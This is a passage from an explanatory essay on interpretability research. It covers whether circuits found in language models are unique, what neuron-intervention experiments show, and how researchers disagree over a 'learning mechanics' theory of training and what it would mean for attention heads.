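Mahale varied the search method while keeping the text and the model largely fixed. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, so they did not seem to be versions of one mechanism. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and asked only whether the early, middle or late layers were mainly responsible, 27% of pairs still disagreed,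 against 38% for random circuits.

The two results are compatible, since a single search method could be consistent across different texts while different methods disagree. Some of the disagreements Mahale reports may also be differences in emphasis. A circuit for this task has to detect the repeated name and then copy the other one, so "early layers" and "late layers" could describe the start and end of the same process. The low agreement in behaviour is evidence against this explanation for most pairs, but the study covers only one small model and one task.

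In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested groups of 12 neurons in the MLPs of four models from three families. The answer to one question about *The Lion King* was "Scar", but the model first had to identify Simba as the main character. Overwriting 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B with their values from the simpler question about the main character made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that four neurons were enough.

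For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. Among the questions whose answers the full group reversed, this was true of 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results and calls this finding exploratory.

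Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why the choice of intervention matters. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other cities also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions, but the zeroing result alone could have been taken as evidence that they held information about the city. Setting an attention head's output to zero could mislead in the same way.

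Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for accounts of how a trained model works than for theories of learning. Training produces one definite set of weights, and a theory of learning can try to predict those weights or what different training runs have in common. But if two incompatible accounts of why a head attended to a token pass every test so far, researchers need a new test that would give different results depending on which account is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we could also accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the model. If we want a unique explanation, we need stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for the parts of the model it leaves out.

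### What different researchers want from a theory

Researchers also disagree about what kind of theory to look for. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a theory of training modelled on the branches of physics that deal with motion and forces. They want it to be:

- fundamental, so that it eventually derives its assumptions from how training works
- mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative claims
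- predictive, with claims that simple experiments can check
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together
- intuitive, preferring simple insights to technical complexity
- useful for engineering, including the design of datasets and work on AI safety
- humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working

The neural feature ansatz is mathematical and easy to test, but it isn't yet fundamental in this sense, because theorists have only partly explained why it holds.

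Simon and colleagues cite solvable models of attention but don't offer a general theory of it. They leave open whether such models can explain attention in deep networks that learn nonlinear functions. They say interpretability researchers discovered induction heads and theorists then set out to explain them.

Their most general point about attention heads concerns a symmetry. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged, and when training takes very small steps, this symmetry keeps certain quantities constant. For the standard attention head, one of them is:

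W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

This law holds for any training text, so it can't predict what a head will attend to. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. In the near term, they hope for "local theories" of parts of a model.

*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results people already knew, and that engineers have found little use for it apart from rules for adjusting training settings as models grow. The reviewer sees "no hope" that even a successful version of the theory will reveal the algorithms inside a particular network or be a rigorous tool for auditing one.

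The first criticism applies to the theories of induction heads, which came after researchers had found the heads. The second applies to individual heads, but a theory could explain why models develop a certain kind of head without predicting which heads will become that kind.

The reviewer does not object to toy models in general. In a reply to a comment, the reviewer says that simple models of how networks store more features than they have dimensions inspired sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. The commenter argued that the poor connection between theory and the largest models is a reason to study the structure of data instead. The reviewer doubts that a theory of data would be more useful. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who supports the programme also considers data an important gap, but has not yet found a satisfying theory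 of it.

Other researchers may not need a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" camp in interpretability that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. In the harmful-intent experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, weakening one feature restored most of the correct answers, and the researchers didn't need to know how training had created that feature.

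The drawback is that researchers may have to start again with each new model and behaviour. They can also miss the limits of a mechanism, as they did in early explanations of the head that responds to years, before they tried many different years. A theory of learning could help by predicting which mechanisms will reappear in the next model.

The table compares what each position would count as success. The last column applies these standards to attention.

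| Position | Success in general | A possible success for attention |
|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Accurate predictions of coarse statistics from the data, architecture and training method | Predicting the share of heads with a sink before training the model |
| Sceptics of learning mechanics | New predictions of practical use, or an account of a particular network's algorithms | Predicting an unknown type of head and then finding it in a large model |
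| Circuit-level description | Interventions that work in the case at hand | Predicting which change to the keys will redirect a head, including on new prompts |

*Thoughts on learning mechanics* proposes another standard, predicting from theory how quickly a model's loss falls as it gets more data or computing power. That rate depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together, so a correct prediction would suggest that theorists had the right framework. But a theory could meet this standard without predicting what any attention head attends to.

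One experiment might satisfy all three camps. Suppose a theory predicted that a model trained without rhyming poems would still learn to copy repeated words but would not develop attention heads that match rhymes. Researchers could publish the prediction, train models with and without the poems, and suppress the rhyme features in the keys of any heads that seemed to use them.
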